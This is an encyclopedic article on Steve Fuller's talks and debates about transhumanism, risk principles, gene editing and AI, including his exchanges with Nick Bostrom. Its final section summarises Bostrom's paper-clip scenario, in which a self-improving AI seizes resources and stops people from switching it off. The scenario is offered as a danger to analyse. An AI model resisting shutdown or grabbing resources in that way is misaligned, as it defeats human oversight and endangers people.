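# Steve Fuller's public debates and talks on transhumanism and AI

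## The case Fuller makes, and where Fuller has made it

Steve Fuller is an American philosopher and sociologist who holds the Auguste Comte Chair in Social Epistemology at the University of Warwick. In lectures, debates, podcasts and books, he argues that humanity should take more technological risks, including those of remaking the human body and mind. That makes him a transhumanist, though he is also one of the movement's harsher critics. Transhumanists think technology should extend distinctively human capacities beyond their present biological limits.

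Fuller trained in the history and philosophy of science and made his name in social epistemology, the study of how societies produce knowledge and how they should organise that work. He founded the field's first journal in 1987. In 2002 he debated the French sociologist Bruno Latour in Hong Kong on whether research still needs a strong distinction between humans and non-humans (Simbürger, 2023, *Presentación de Steve Fuller*). He came to transhumanism through research policy. Virtual Futures' *Who will recognise Humanity 2.0*, a summary of a 2011 talk, traces his interest to a European Union project of 2006 to 2009 on "converging technologies", an attempt to combine nanotechnology, biology, information science and cognitive science for human enhancement. Asking how to organise research leads to asking what it is for, and Fuller said in that talk that science had largely been about "stepping-up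 humanity" all along.

Three books followed: *Humanity 2.0* (2011), *Preparing for Life in Humanity 2.0* (2012) and, with the lawyer and sociologist Veronika Lipinska, *The Proactionary Imperative* (2014). The interviewer who goes by Socrates treats them as a trilogy in *Prof. Steve Fuller on Transhumanism* (2019). Fuller then published *Nietzschean Meditations* (2020). The Berggruen Institute's short profile, *Steve Fuller*, lists posts at the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank for high-technology environmentalism, and at the transhumanist Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). Both have published or promoted his work, so a fair part of the record comes from friendly hosts.

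### The terms, and the two principles

Fuller uses "posthumanism" for the rival view that humans should give up their claim to a privileged place in nature. Other writers use the word differently, often for whatever comes after us. In a sixteen-minute talk at the Royal Society in 2019, preserved through the Lifeboat Foundation's *The Fork in the Road for the Future of Humanity*, Fuller presents transhumanism and posthumanism as radically different futures. They are divided over human exceptionalism, the belief that humans differ from other animals in a way that gives them special standing.

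Transhumanists also defend morphological freedom, the freedom to change one's own body or to live in another form. Fuller regards this as the latest development in liberalism, because it would let people choose their bodies, as they came to choose their social status, instead of simply inheriting them. From the late eighteenth century, the law increasingly let people settle their status by contract, so a son could sell his labour in the city instead of following his father's trade.

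Under the precautionary principle, those who propose an action that could cause widespread harm must show that it is safe. The Wingspread Declaration of 1998 explicitly puts the burden of proof on the proponent. Max More, a transhumanist philosopher, quotes that wording in *The Proactionary Principle* (2005) in order to reverse it. Under his proactionary principle, the freedom to innovate deserves protection, whoever wants a restriction carries the burden of proof, and the drawbacks of restriction and the loss of opportunities count as fully as direct effects. However, one of the principle's ten rules allows restrictions where a possible harm is both severe and significantly probable.

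The two principles are opposites only if precaution is taken in its strong form, which requires innovators to prove safety. Fuller usually argues against this form. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, which More also quotes, lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. That wording does not require innovators to prove safety. In *The precautionary principle under fire*, Read and O'Riordan defend precaution in similarly mild terms, as a call to pause and review before adopting innovations that might prove disastrous.

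### The argument step by step

The fullest spoken version of the case is Fuller's interview with the British futurist Luke Robert Mason on the FUTURES Podcast, *Dawn of the Transhuman Era w/ Prof. Steve Fuller* (24 June 2020). Fuller starts from the claim that consciousness, rationality and control over our surroundings make us human. He says that from the ancient Greeks until about the eighteenth century, "human" primarily meant a set of properties. Upright apes typically had these properties, but not every upright ape counted as human, and even those who did needed education and training. In this view, the body was a source of resistance that had to be moulded.

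If that is right, the body is a platform that matters because of the capacities it supports, and it makes sense to ask whether another platform would support them better.

Fuller continues that doctors already think this way. Before the mid-nineteenth century, they mostly helped people cope with a natural span of growth, decline and death. Since then they have aimed to prevent death, and have come to treat the body as something that should keep performing indefinitely. Gene technology, consciousness-expanding drugs and cyborg implants continue the same project. This is the cleverest step in Fuller's argument, because a critic who accepts a pacemaker has to say where the acceptable improvements stop. But it doesn't fully establish his position. A patient may want forty more years in her body precisely because she thinks she *is* that body, and the history of medicine fits her view as well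 as his.

Fuller's next argument is about risk. As he tells it, Darwin held that a well-adapted animal lives in balance with its environment and reproduces without exhausting it. Humans have instead built sciences and industries whose risks grow with each generation, and Fuller challenges evolutionary psychologists to explain why a mere animal would do that. His own explanation is theological. The contrast is less sharp than he makes it, since many animal populations overshoot their food supply and crash. But he wants to conclude that humans stand apart by their "capacity for successful risk taking", as the publisher's description of *The Proactionary Imperative* puts it. The Kurzweil Library's *The proactionary imperative, with Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipinska* (2014) reproduces that description.

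Much depends on the word "successful". Species that gamble and lose leave no one to record the loss, so a run of past wins is poor evidence about the next bet, particularly when the stakes are growing. Fuller does not deny this; he told Mason that we might bumble our way into extinction. His reply, in the Breakthrough Institute's *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part Two*, is that standing still in a changing world is itself a formula for extinction. This rightly frames the question as a comparison of two dangers, but it does not show which is greater.

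In a 2013 essay, which the Breakthrough Institute reprinted as *The Proactionary Principle*, Fuller distinguishes between governments that mainly protect people and those that mainly promote them. He warns that protective governments can come to treat minimising risk as an end in itself. He thinks today's review boards would seriously object to much of the path-breaking laboratory research done on humans and other mammals before about 1980. That may be true, but he counts only the good experiments that a board might have stopped. He adds that precautionary policy relies too much on today's science, because a model that predicts catastrophe in fifty years will itself be replaced in twenty-five. But the new model may predict something worse.

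Fuller told the Breakthrough Institute that laboratory tests, simulations and trials only map what an innovation might do. When several technologies act together on human beings, he argues, only direct intervention in the real world can supply the missing knowledge. He therefore wants the proactionary principle to govern innovation, with precaution as a side constraint that its advocates must justify case by case. He takes this to be roughly the reverse of European law. One scheme is seasteading, in which ships with laboratories would float just outside territorial waters and vetted people would contract to take part in experiments too risky for ordinary approval. Fuller would require all results, good or bad, to be made public.

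Fuller also wants the injured to be supported. *The Proactionary Imperative*, which he also discussed with the philosopher John Danaher on Philosophical Disquisitions (2017), calls for a new conception of the welfare state to deal with the setbacks. In his text, More mainly calls for fair accounting and the liberty to experiment, whereas Fuller wants the state involved in risk as well.

### Up and down instead of left and right

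Fuller reasons that if attitudes to risk go this deep, they should eventually reorganise politics. He made this prediction in a May 2012 Project Syndicate column, *The Future of Ideological Conflict*, citing falling voter turnout as a sign that the old left-right spectrum was weakening. *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part One* (Breakthrough Institute, 2014) explains how the change would happen. It describes the left as an uneasy alliance of technocrats, who plan from the top, and communitarians, who build from the bottom, and the right as an alliance of traditionalists and libertarians. Fuller expects both alliances to split, with technocrats joining libertarians in a risk-taking "up" wing and communitarians joining traditionalists in a risk-averse "down" wing. He borrowed these terms from the futurist Fereidoun Esfandiary, who called himself FM-2030 and thought of the cosmos as humanity's canvas.

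By 2020 Fuller was placing transhumanists in the "up" camp and Greta Thunberg, Extinction Rebellion and Pope Francis in the "down" camp, the pope because he ties the precariousness of the planet to that of the poor. Fuller told Mason that the shift came about because left and right competed for control of the state, and younger people no longer expect the state to put society right. He spoke about the theme at a TEDx event in Reykjavik in 2015, which the University of Warwick's *Media* page lists, and on Andrew Heaton's podcast The Political Orphanage in 2023.

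This forecast has little support. Falling turnout may show that people have tired of parties, but not that they are sorting themselves by appetite for risk, and many people would be up-wing about medicine and down-wing about the climate. Fuller conceded in 2014 that an up-wing manifesto is not the same as "a promising electoral prospect". The up/down axis has lasted better as a way of classifying ideologies. Alexander Thomas's *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* (2025) criticises the up wing as a "view from nowhere", but uses the same axis to trace the up wing's influence on techno-utopian and authoritarian thought and its growing links to political power.

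### Quarrels with other transhumanists

The platform idea explains why Aubrey de Grey and Ray Kurzweil sign the same transhumanist manifestos even though, as Fuller points out, their projects are contrary. De Grey wants us to live indefinitely in the bodies we were born with, while Kurzweil wants us to upload our minds into machines and leave biology behind. Both see the body as a platform and disagree only about which platform is best. Fuller thinks that either project, if it succeeded, could undermine the human exceptionalism it was meant to extend.

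De Grey argues that people who live forever would need few children or none, which eases the worry about overpopulation. Fuller objects to the lack of children. He thinks humans are distinguished partly by their ability to rethink the world from scratch, and that radical rethinking comes mainly from new people who aren't burdened by the past. A stable population of healthy immortals with perfect memories would have no such newcomers. He insists that exceptionalism belongs to the species and not the individual, so someone who could live forever might still have a duty to make way for others (or, he adds cheerfully, to go and colonise another planet). The argument is strong against a world with no births but weaker if there are some, because the obstacle to new ideas is then presumably older people's hold on posts and money, and term limits might loosen that without anyone dying.

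Kurzweil's route raises a different difficulty, which is why anyone would need a biological body once a few uploaded brains are running better in silicon. Fuller sees an early version of this question in the prospect of machines displacing doctors and lawyers. This was a change of emphasis from 2014, when he told the Breakthrough Institute that intelligent technologies were not especially damaging to human job prospects, and that the people to watch were those who would choose to remain unenhanced. The difficulty also comes partly from his own premises, because if only the capacities matter and silicon serves them better, the biological human has little to add. His political answer is a "republic of humanity", a society of equals open to very different bodies, including those of machines and animals, but he admits that finding a common standard for membership would be an enormous challenge.

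He complains that transhumanists rarely attempt this kind of politics. When they do think collectively, he says, they talk about existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future), and above all about superintelligence, an intellect far beyond human ability in almost every field. He accuses them, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in particular, of wanting superintelligence half the time and saying it will destroy us the other half.

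Fuller would rather transhumanists read Friedrich Nietzsche. In Fuller's account, faith in a creator had given humans a special status and encouraged them to do science, but through science they learned that they were animals, and they lost their faith. Nietzsche refused to settle for that and held that humans would have to re-establish their standing by their own efforts, knowing that they might well fail. Fuller sees little of this attitude in transhumanists who always predict breakthroughs just within their own lifetimes. He thinks they should admit that the research is dangerous, take the risks themselves, expect "a lot of carnage along the way", and believe in the project even if only later generations benefit.

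The demand for honesty is attractive, but it blurs the difference between risking your own life, as Nietzsche's hero does, and sacrificing other people. In the same interview, Fuller looks back on the "self-sacrifice and sacrificing of others" in the history of science and says we need to recover that spirit, but courage doesn't justify sacrificing others.

### The appearances

Transhumanism is a minor part of Fuller's public debates. The Institute of Art and Ideas (IAI), a British organiser of philosophy festivals, has 25 videos on its current speaker page, *Steve Fuller*, and most concern science, truth and religion. Judging by their titles, only three are about enhancement or AI: the solo talk "How to Play God", a debate on gene editing, and a debate on AI in science with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. An older IAI page, also titled *Steve Fuller*, gives subtitles but no dates.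 The Lifeboat Foundation's *AI and the mysteries of reality* (2026) carries the announcement of the AI debate.

The rest of the record is patchy. The University of Warwick's *What Should Be Our Attitude Towards Risk* (2016) has audio of Fuller's full debate with the philosopher and Green politician Rupert Read, and IEET (2017) links to video of a talk in Birmingham. For two London panels, Integral Options (2011) and Kings Place's *FUTURES Podcast Live* (2023) give the speakers and the subject, but not who disagreed with whom. The table lists debates and panels first, then talks and interviews.

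| Form | Date | Event | Other speakers | Question or subject | Surviving record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 2002 | Hong Kong | Bruno Latour | Does research still need a strong distinction between humans and non-humans? | Journal text of 2003, noted by Simbürger |
| Panel | October 2011 | RSA, London | Rachel Armstrong, China Miéville, Sarah Chan; Andy Miah (chair) | The place of "the human" in today's societies | Notice at Integral Options |
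| Debate | 4 March 2016 | Warwick | Rupert Read | Precautionary or proactionary? | Two-hour audio, University of Warwick |
| Panel | 16 February 2023 | Kings Place, London | Elise Bohan, Anders Sandberg; Luke Robert Mason (host) | What would enhancement mean for humankind? | Notice from Kings Place |
| Debate | Undated | IAI, "Evolutionary Masters of the Universe" | David Malone, Angela Saini, Natalie Kofler | How will gene editing change humanity? | Video, IAI |
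| Debate | Undated; notice of April 2026 | IAI, "AI and the mysteries of reality" | Roman Yampolskiy, Suzanne Livingston, Güneş Taylor | Can AI make genuine discoveries? | Video, IAI; notice, Lifeboat Foundation |
| Talk | February 2009 | TEDx Warwick | None | The future of humanity | Video, University of Warwick |
| Talk | 2011 | Virtual Futures | None | Who will recognise Humanity 2.0? | Written summary, Virtual Futures |
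| Talk | 13 September 2014 | London Futurists | Veronika Lipinska | *The Proactionary Imperative* | Notice, The Kurzweil Library |
| Interview | October 2014 | Breakthrough Institute | Staff interviewer | Up-wingers and the proactionary principle | Text in two parts, Breakthrough Institute |
| Talk | May 2015 | TEDx Reykjavik | None | From left-right to up-down | Video, University of Warwick |
| Talk | Posted January 2017 | University of Birmingham | None | Transhumanism and the future of capitalism | Video with questions, IEET |
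| Interview | January 2017 | Philosophical Disquisitions | John Danaher | *The Proactionary Imperative* | Audio, Philosophical Disquisitions |
| Interview | Posted 25 August 2019 | Singularity Weblog | Socrates | What is human? | Audio and video, Socrates |
| Talk | 25 September 2019 | Royal Society, London | None | Transhumanism or posthumanism | Sixteen-minute video, Lifeboat Foundation |
| Interview | 24 June 2020 | FUTURES Podcast | Luke Robert Mason | *Nietzschean Meditations* | Transcript and video, FUTURES Podcast |
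| Interview | 9 August 2023 | The Political Orphanage | Andrew Heaton | Up-wing and down-wing | Audio, The Political Orphanage |
| Talk | Undated | IAI, "How to Play God" | None | What kind of deity do you want to be? | Video, IAI |

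## Should risky enhancement be allowed before it is shown to be safe?

### Read and Fuller at Warwick

On 4 March 2016 Fuller debated Rupert Read of the University of East Anglia on whether our attitude towards risk should be precautionary or proactionary, at an event sponsored by the Warwick Social Theory Centre. The audio accompanying the University of Warwick's *Debate* (2016) includes the audience discussion and is the only account of what the two men said to each other. Both have also argued their cases in print.

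The notice for the debate contrasted people who see risk as a threat with people who see it as an opportunity. Fuller likes to divide the field this way, but the division fits Read rather badly, because Read's principle is aimed at one kind of risk and doesn't address most others.

Read puts the burden of proof on innovators, as the strong precautionary principle does. In 2014, he, the risk engineer Nassim Nicholas Taleb and others gave this idea a statistical form, which the University of East Anglia summarises in *Are some risks just too big to take?* The principle applies to risks that are systemic, meaning that harm spreads from where it began, and "fat-tailed", meaning that rare and unpredictable extremes make up much of the danger. Read's concern in these cases is ruin, meaning far-reaching and permanent harm. If an action could bring ruin and a safer option exists, the action's advocates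 must show that the risk is zero.

If a society keeps taking gambles that each carry a one in a thousand chance of ruin, its chance of surviving n of them is 0.999 to the power n, or about 37 per cent after a thousand gambles and under 1 per cent after five thousand. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis assumes that a society can continue after a loss. Earlier gains don't make up for ruin, because it destroys the future in which people would have enjoyed them.

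However, the argument works only if the risk stays roughly constant. If we learned enough from each gamble to halve the danger of the next, the total risk would never exceed 0.2 per cent, however many gambles we took. Fuller has something like this in mind in *Towards a Proactionary Welfare State* (2014), where he pictures humanity as "a seasoned gambler" who keeps raising the stakes but "loses affordably" and picks up clues for the next wager. Ruin can't count as losing affordably, so he and Read ought to agree on the very worst cases. But a gambler who keeps raising the stakes may well end up betting more than he can afford to lose, and Fuller doesn't explain how humanity would know when to stop.

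Read doubts that we will learn from experience in time. He points out in *Precaution vs Promethean*, which names Fuller as an able representative of the other side, that nobody can have evidence of things that haven't happened yet. Read's main example is genetically modified crops. He fears that they will cross with wild plants until no one can remove the altered genes, and he thinks ten harmless harvests prove very little on nature's timescale. If the harm is irreversible, the knowledge that Fuller hopes to gain by direct intervention comes too late.

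Taken strictly, though, this sets a standard that no new crop could meet, since no finite number of trials can show that a risk is zero. Much then depends on who decides which risks are potentially ruinous, and the University of East Anglia itself notes that not everyone shares Read's view of modified crops. Critics also call precaution paranoid, and Read gave a talk on this charge at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford two weeks before he met Fuller. The Oxford Martin School's *The Precautionary Principle reworked* (2016) outlines his answer. He argues that the charge fails once the principle is directed at ruin, but he makes an exception for genuine triage, where there may be no safe path.

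Fuller's reply in print is that caution also harms people. The notice for a workshop he hosted, the University of Warwick's *The Future of Governance in a Risky World* (2013), describes proactionaries as people who see avoiding risk as an irreversible harm because of the opportunities lost. *Knowing and acting* (Holbrook and Briggle, 2013) quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's example of strict review of new medicines, which protects patients from badly tested drugs but also keeps good drugs from patients who need them. Some patients may die waiting for a drug, and that harm is as irreversible as a death caused by the drug.

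This doesn't answer Read's argument about ruin, because people die when a drug is delayed, but there is still a future in which it can be made. It is an objection to broader kinds of precaution. If an implant or a longevity drug harms only the volunteers who try it, the harm is not systemic, and Read's 2014 principle gives no reason to forbid it. Much of what transhumanists want to try on themselves is of this kind.

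Fuller also thinks that people adapt to losses they once feared. He writes that the motor car's opponents were often right, since it did pollute the air and isolate people from nature. But a new generation came to value speed and convenience, and catalytic converters and tighter pollution laws dealt with the worst effects. The example is a little awkward for him because those laws were restrictions, and the car's contribution to climate change is the kind of slow, systemic harm that worries Read.

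Fuller seems reluctant to place any technology under precaution from the start. When an audience member, David Wood, suggested experiments to make bioweapons deadlier as a candidate, Fuller told the FUTURES Podcast that he didn't want deadlier weapons either, but that the same biology probably has all kinds of good uses. He said he could give no general answer short of an international arms agreement.

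### Are the two principles really opposed?

Three years before the Read debate, the philosophers Britt Holbrook and Adam Briggle, both then at the University of North Texas, argued that the two principles are not fundamentally opposed. Their main example is fracking. In 1947 engineers pumped a thousand gallons of thickened petrol into a Kansas gas well, with unimpressive results. By 1949 a refined method had raised production by an average of 75 per cent at 332 wells. The engineers had good reason to keep experimenting, but they were learning about output, not groundwater. A drilling company and the people who drink the water therefore have different views of how much we should know before we act.

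Holbrook and Briggle place the proactionary and precautionary principles on a continuum. One extreme ignores every risk and the other forbids every innovation, but both are caricatures that nobody seriously holds. Max More compares innovation to planting flowers and then weeding out the diseased ones, whereas a precautionary gardener would inspect the seeds first. Since More would not plant in total ignorance, the two approaches differ in degree.

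Holbrook and Briggle also suspect that people often choose the principle that suits the policy they favor. The Sierra Club, an American environmental group, is precautionary about fracking but proactionary about wind and solar power. Holbrook and Briggle would therefore stop arguing about the burden of proof and ask about the "burden of risk": who must do the research to reduce uncertainty, who will suffer which harms, and who will remedy them.

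Fuller and his co-author Veronika Lipinska answered Holbrook and Briggle in three days of emails, published as Briggle, Fuller and colleagues' *Exchange on Holbrook and Briggle's "Knowing and Acting"* (2013). Lipinska agreed that both sides want scientists to assess risks. But she argued that a policymaker must then decide whether to go ahead, and that a principle at that stage expresses a moral judgement about how much risk is acceptable. She objected that Holbrook and Briggle had turned the precautionary principle into a mere tool of inquiry. Holbrook replied that he intended to weaken it as a principle, because he wanted people to judge each case rather than let a formula decide.

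Fuller asked, "What is a human being for?" Precautionaries, he wrote, think our lives have meaning as part of nature, while proactionaries think we give meaning to a nature that otherwise has none. He added that judges always have to balance several principles and differ in which they put first. For example, a judge can presume that fracking is bad until its backers show that the damage will be minimal, or that it is good until its opponents show that damage is probable.

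Fuller has the stronger argument on this practical point. Evidence about a new technology is usually thin, and when it is, the decision depends on the presumption, so even a continuum needs a default. But Lipinska went too far in calling precaution a cookie-cutter that leaves no room for judgement. Under the European Commission's guidelines, which Holbrook and Briggle describe, officials who invoke the precautionary principle must still act proportionately and consistently and weigh costs against benefits.

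Holbrook also worried that a default brings a whole philosophy into policy without open acknowledgement ("we are gods, and all that"). Fuller would prefer to make the philosophy explicit, and suggested that precautionaries and proactionaries might organise like political parties so that everyone else could see what was at stake. Briggle granted that Fuller uses principles to open up the deeper questions, rather than to end the conversation as others do. Briggle and Holbrook kept to their view in a later version of the paper, *Knowledge kills action*, which argues that principles should play a limited role in policy.

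The Guardian ran a series on the subject in July 2013, with contributions from Fuller, Andy Stirling, Tracey Brown and Jack Stilgoe. The STEPS Centre lists Stirling's article of 8 July, "Why the precautionary principle matters". Holbrook and Briggle had already used Stirling's academic work to argue that precaution is compatible with scientific risk assessment.

### Gene editing and the state

Fuller's debate on gene editing at the Institute of Art and Ideas raised the separate question of what the state should do once people can alter their children. The filmmaker and politician David Malone hosted it, and the institute posted a nine-minute extract, *Should gene editing be regulated?*, in March 2022. In the extract, the science journalist Angela Saini discusses problems with society's idea of perfection. Natalie Kofler, a molecular biologist who founded the Editing Nature project at Yale,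 treats limited access to the editing tool CRISPR as an issue of privilege. Fuller, who takes up about half of the extract, says that the state has to provide a regulatory framework.

Neither principle handles Saini's theme well. Both concern whether an intervention will cause harm, but a society with a prejudiced idea of the perfect human could edit its children safely and still wrong them and others.

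Fuller champions risk, but he also demands regulation, which separates him from libertarian transhumanists. Libertarians see an experiment as mainly a matter between a willing subject and a willing scientist, and think the state should only enforce their contract. Fuller wants the state to organise the risk-taking. In his 2014 essay he complains that only self-described entrepreneurs have a licence to take risks openly, perhaps because they had money to begin with, and he wants a welfare state that extends this licence to everyone. He told the FUTURES Podcast that without some idea of a welfare state, transhumanism would just exaggerate existing differences. His enthusiasm for floating laboratories beyond territorial waters fits badly with this role for the state, since a state can't easily regulate or insure what happens outside its jurisdiction.

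Inequality was also the theme when Fuller appeared on *Team Human*, the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff's podcast. Rushkoff calls being human a team sport and thinks evolution rests more on collaboration than competition. He challenged Fuller on whether living as gods would serve humanity or merely add to existing inequality, injustice and environmental catastrophe. The notes to the episode, *You Shall Be As Gods*, describe this as common ground between the two men, despite their very different perspectives. In 2020, Fuller named inequality as one of transhumanism's two most serious ethical dilemmas.

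Fuller's remedy is equality of opportunity. He told the Breakthrough Institute that the welfare state has historically aimed to reduce unearned advantage, not all advantage. If a rich couple buys a genetic improvement for an embryo, the child gains an unearned advantage that she can pass on to her own children. By Fuller's standard, the state would have to offer the same improvement to everyone or stop the sale.

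### Who bears the harm when an experiment fails?

John Danaher discussed risky enhancement with Fuller in January 2017, in the Philosophical Disquisitions episode *Steve Fuller on Transhumanism and the Proactionary Imperative* (2017). Nearly twelve minutes of the episode cover risk, consent and compensation, under the title "freedom from suffering or a freedom to suffer?" The episode notes give only the topic, but Fuller had set out his answer in writing three years earlier.

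Fuller told the Breakthrough Institute that where precautionaries see irreversible loss, proactionaries think about compensation for damages. In his 2014 essay, he accepts that many past experiments were risky and often violent, and says we should encourage comparable levels of risk today. He calls for better monitoring and publicising of results, and for "adequate compensation, if not restitution, for those violated in the process". He would measure progress by how freely and knowledgeably people accept greater risks.

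Fuller is less strict about consent when he discusses specific cases. In 2014 Facebook was criticized for manipulating the news feeds of 700,000 users to study their emotions. Fuller thought the problem was mainly rhetorical, and guessed that most users would have welcomed the research if Facebook had told them clearly that they could use the results themselves. He may be right, but guessing that people would have agreed is not the same as getting their consent. He and Lipinska also consider a "right" or "duty" to take part in science, and a duty would leave even less room to refuse.

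Doha Debates' *Future of Genetics Debate Recap* (2020) explains that germline edits pass to a person's children and grandchildren, whereas somatic edits do not. Suppose a clinic wants to run a germline trial, editing a hundred embryos to prevent a heart disease that would otherwise kill twenty of them in their fifties. Laboratory tests look good but can't show the edit's effects after forty years. Suppose also that the edit would in fact save all twenty but give five of the others a fatal disorder at forty.

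Under the strong precautionary principle, the clinic must show that the edit is safe before the trial. It can't, so there is no trial, and the twenty die of heart disease. Read's narrower principle might not forbid the trial, because harm to a hundred families would not ruin humanity. It would count much more strongly against a plan to sell the edit to millions, since a hidden defect could spread through the population and nobody could recall it.

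Under the proactionary principle, the trial's opponents must show a significant probability of severe harm. They also lack the forty years of data, so the trial goes ahead. Fuller's version would also make the results public and add a compensation fund. If only deaths are counted, the proactionary regulator has done better, with five instead of twenty.

But Holbrook and Briggle ask who bears the risk. Here it fell on five people who had agreed to nothing and lost decades of life, while the parents gave consent and the clinic gained knowledge. The fund can help the five while they are ill, but after they die it can pay only their families. Nor can money replace the missing consent. Unlike an adult volunteer who thinks the compensation too low, an embryo can't refuse to take part.

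The fund's obligations would also have no obvious end. A person who carries the edit on one of her two copies of a gene passes it to half her children on average. If the five and their descendants have two children each, every new generation will include about five carriers.

Fuller responds to the prospect of deaths by arguing that the value of a life is not reducible to living it, and that a proactionary state would reward risk-takers in ways that keep their spirit alive. In 2020 he added that the meaning of a life may be something that other people experience. This is a serious answer for a volunteer who dies testing a drug on herself, and we already honour test pilots in much the same way. It offers little to someone who dies because her parents enrolled her in a gene-editing trial as an embryo. Fuller writes that proactionaries don't want protection from the worst consequences of "their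 actions", but her parents made the decision for her. He also told the FUTURES Podcast that death should be "at least voluntary", a condition her death would not meet.

A better reply would be that nobody consents to their genes. Parents who conceive in the ordinary way also expose a child to inherited disease without asking her, and Fuller's defence of morphological freedom already treats the body we are born with as an inheritance with no special authority. So the lack of consent can't rule out every germline trial. But it does mean that a trial needs a reason that concerns the particular child, such as a grave disease she would otherwise have, and the knowledge humanity would gain doesn't qualify. An edit to remove a fatal childhood disease might therefore go ahead on fairly thin evidence of safety, while an edit to make a healthy child cleverer would need much stronger evidence.

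## Is advanced AI a threat to prevent or an opening to use?

### The 2003 exchange in *Futures*

Fuller was arguing with Nick Bostrom about machine intelligence years before writing his transhumanist books. In 2003 the journal *Futures* published Bostrom's "When Machines Outsmart Humans", written in 1999. Bostrom argued that machines had a substantial probability of outsmarting humans within 50 years, that the consequences would be immense, and that the prospect therefore deserved serious attention. Five commentators responded. Bostrom answered them in "Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously", which quotes long passages from Fuller's commentary, "When History Outsmarts Computers".

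According to Bostrom, Fuller accepted the forecast but doubted that it mattered so much. Fuller wrote that futurologists wrongly see history as led by elites. He thought its course depends on knowledge available to "a critical mass of reasonably well-resourced people", and gave the recent wave of global terrorism as a violent example. He would take Bostrom's concerns more seriously if there were reasons to think that ordinary middle-class people across the globe would have ready access to superhuman computers. He thought computers were distinctive because existing machines were spreading to more people, who could use them for profit, war, instruction or fun.

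Bostrom replied that the front, the middle and the rear can all influence history at different points. An AI is a program, so once one human-level system exists, people can copy it very cheaply and there may soon be a great many. He didn't know how long ordinary people would have to wait for their own, but he thought even a few systems could have large effects. For example, they might design molecular assemblers, hypothetical machines that build products, including copies of themselves, molecule by molecule. These could then make cheap goods, computers to run more AIs, or weapons of mass destruction.

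Bostrom's point doesn't depend on assemblers, which are still hypothetical. A technology can change history even if few have access to it. Only a handful of states have ever had nuclear weapons, yet those weapons have shaped world politics since 1945.

Fuller also expected the machines' heuristics, or rules of thumb, to fail on genuinely new problems. He thought that solving familiar problems faster than humans would not especially impress the people who decide whether a machine counts as a person. To be recognized as a knower, and by extension as a moral agent, a machine would probably have to solve problems that had "eluded human cognition".

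Bostrom answered that he had proposed to build the machine by reverse-engineering the human brain. If that worked, the machine could use every heuristic we use, plus any others discovered on the way, and would be at least as good as we are at new problems. This is a fair answer, but it depends on the reverse-engineering working, and Bostrom himself thought the software would be harder to get right than the computing power or the sensors.

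### Fuller's replies to *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) is mostly about the dangers of advanced AI. In its best-known thought experiment, a machine whose goal is to make paper clips can improve its own program. As its abilities grow, it takes over more and more of the planet's resources for paper clips and destroys humanity in the process. Almost any goal gives a machine a reason to acquire resources and to stop people from switching it off, so a harmless-sounding goal could have terrible results even if the machine has no malice towards us.

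In a September 2015 essay for IEET, Fuller called this way of thinking "rather un-transhumanist in spirit" because Bostrom treats risk as a threat rather than an opportunity. He classed Bostrom's outlook as precautionary, but that label oversimplifies Bostrom's views in 2003. Bostrom told another commentator that year that machine intelligence might reduce some other risks, and that it was far from obvious that slowing its development would make it safer. In a second essay, published in March 2016, Fuller acknowledged that Bostrom does not want to stop AI research.

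The second IEET essay compares existential risk to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that even someone who doubts God exists should believe, because unbelief risks eternal damnation. Fuller thinks talk of existential risk persuades people in the same way, because the size of the catastrophe makes up psychologically for its low probability.

Fuller's comparison to Pascal's wager works only if the probability of catastrophe is tiny. If there is a one in a hundred chance that AI kills all eight billion of us, the expected loss is 80 million lives, which is reason enough to act without appealing to infinite stakes. If the chance is one in a billion, the expected loss is eight lives, and the case for urgent action has to rest on the huge number of people who might otherwise live in the future. Fuller's comparison has some force against this second argument. An old objection to Pascal, that another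 god might punish believers, also applies to it, because a superintelligence we chose not to build might have saved us from some other disaster.

But Fuller offers no estimate of the probability. Since he had accepted that machines might well outsmart us, he needs a separate reason to think we would survive it. He says we are not powerful enough to create a weapon that could annihilate all of humanity, and not so weak that we couldn't recover from our mistakes. The first claim doesn't address Bostrom's scenario, in which the danger comes from a machine that has become far more capable than its makers, so a limit on human power wouldn't limit the machine's power. As for the second, people recover from a flood or an industrial accident partly because nothing is trying to stop them, but such a machine might try.

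Fuller also objects that Bostrom draws too sharp a line between humans and machines. "Where are the cyborgs in this doomsday scenario?" he asks in the 2015 essay. People already move parts of their lives and identities into cyberspace. If the body is only a platform, as Fuller holds, humans and machines may merge, leaving no separate race of machines to destroy us.

That might happen, but the paper-clip scenario requires only one powerful machine that hasn't merged with anybody. A world full of cyborgs would be safe only if they became capable enough to restrain that machine in time.

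Fuller thinks the main danger is that we will become like machines. He draws on Langdon Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977), a history of the fear that technology will run out of control. In that older literature, this was a greater worry than machines dominating us. Fuller connects it with what social psychologists call adaptive preference formation, in which people come to want the kind of world they think most likely because wanting it makes them feel secure. Whether humanity has come through a great technological change then depends largely on whether people, perhaps of the next generation, have acquired values that let them see it as an improvement.

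Fuller is probably right that this is how people come to terms with new technology. But it is far too easy a standard of success, because any future will meet it if the people living in it like it. He partly admits this at the end of the essay, when he says that people who don't survive the transition, or who formed their values before it, might not agree that it went well. The standard also requires that some people survive, so that there is a next generation to approve.

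### Preparing for the day after Doomsday

Fuller prefers to think about catastrophe as Herman Kahn did. Kahn was a strategist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and one of the models for Dr Strangelove. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), he asked what people would do after a nuclear war. Fuller's example is a war that kills between a quarter and a half of the world's population, and he concludes that we should start developing the technologies we would need the day after. He thinks this is politically easier than trying to prevent the disaster through, for example, unilateral nuclear disarmament.

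Fuller also thinks that preparing for catastrophe brings benefits "even – and especially – if Doomsday never happens." He credits the internet to American defence planners' desire for communications that could survive an attack. Cold War money from the federal government also helped to build Silicon Valley. In the 2015 essay he adds social benefits. Kahn had suggested that a nuclear war would increase tolerance of biological diversity, because radiation would cause so many mutations. Fuller says that such projections gave people in the 1960s grounds to promote racially mixed marriages and surroundings better suited to disabled people.

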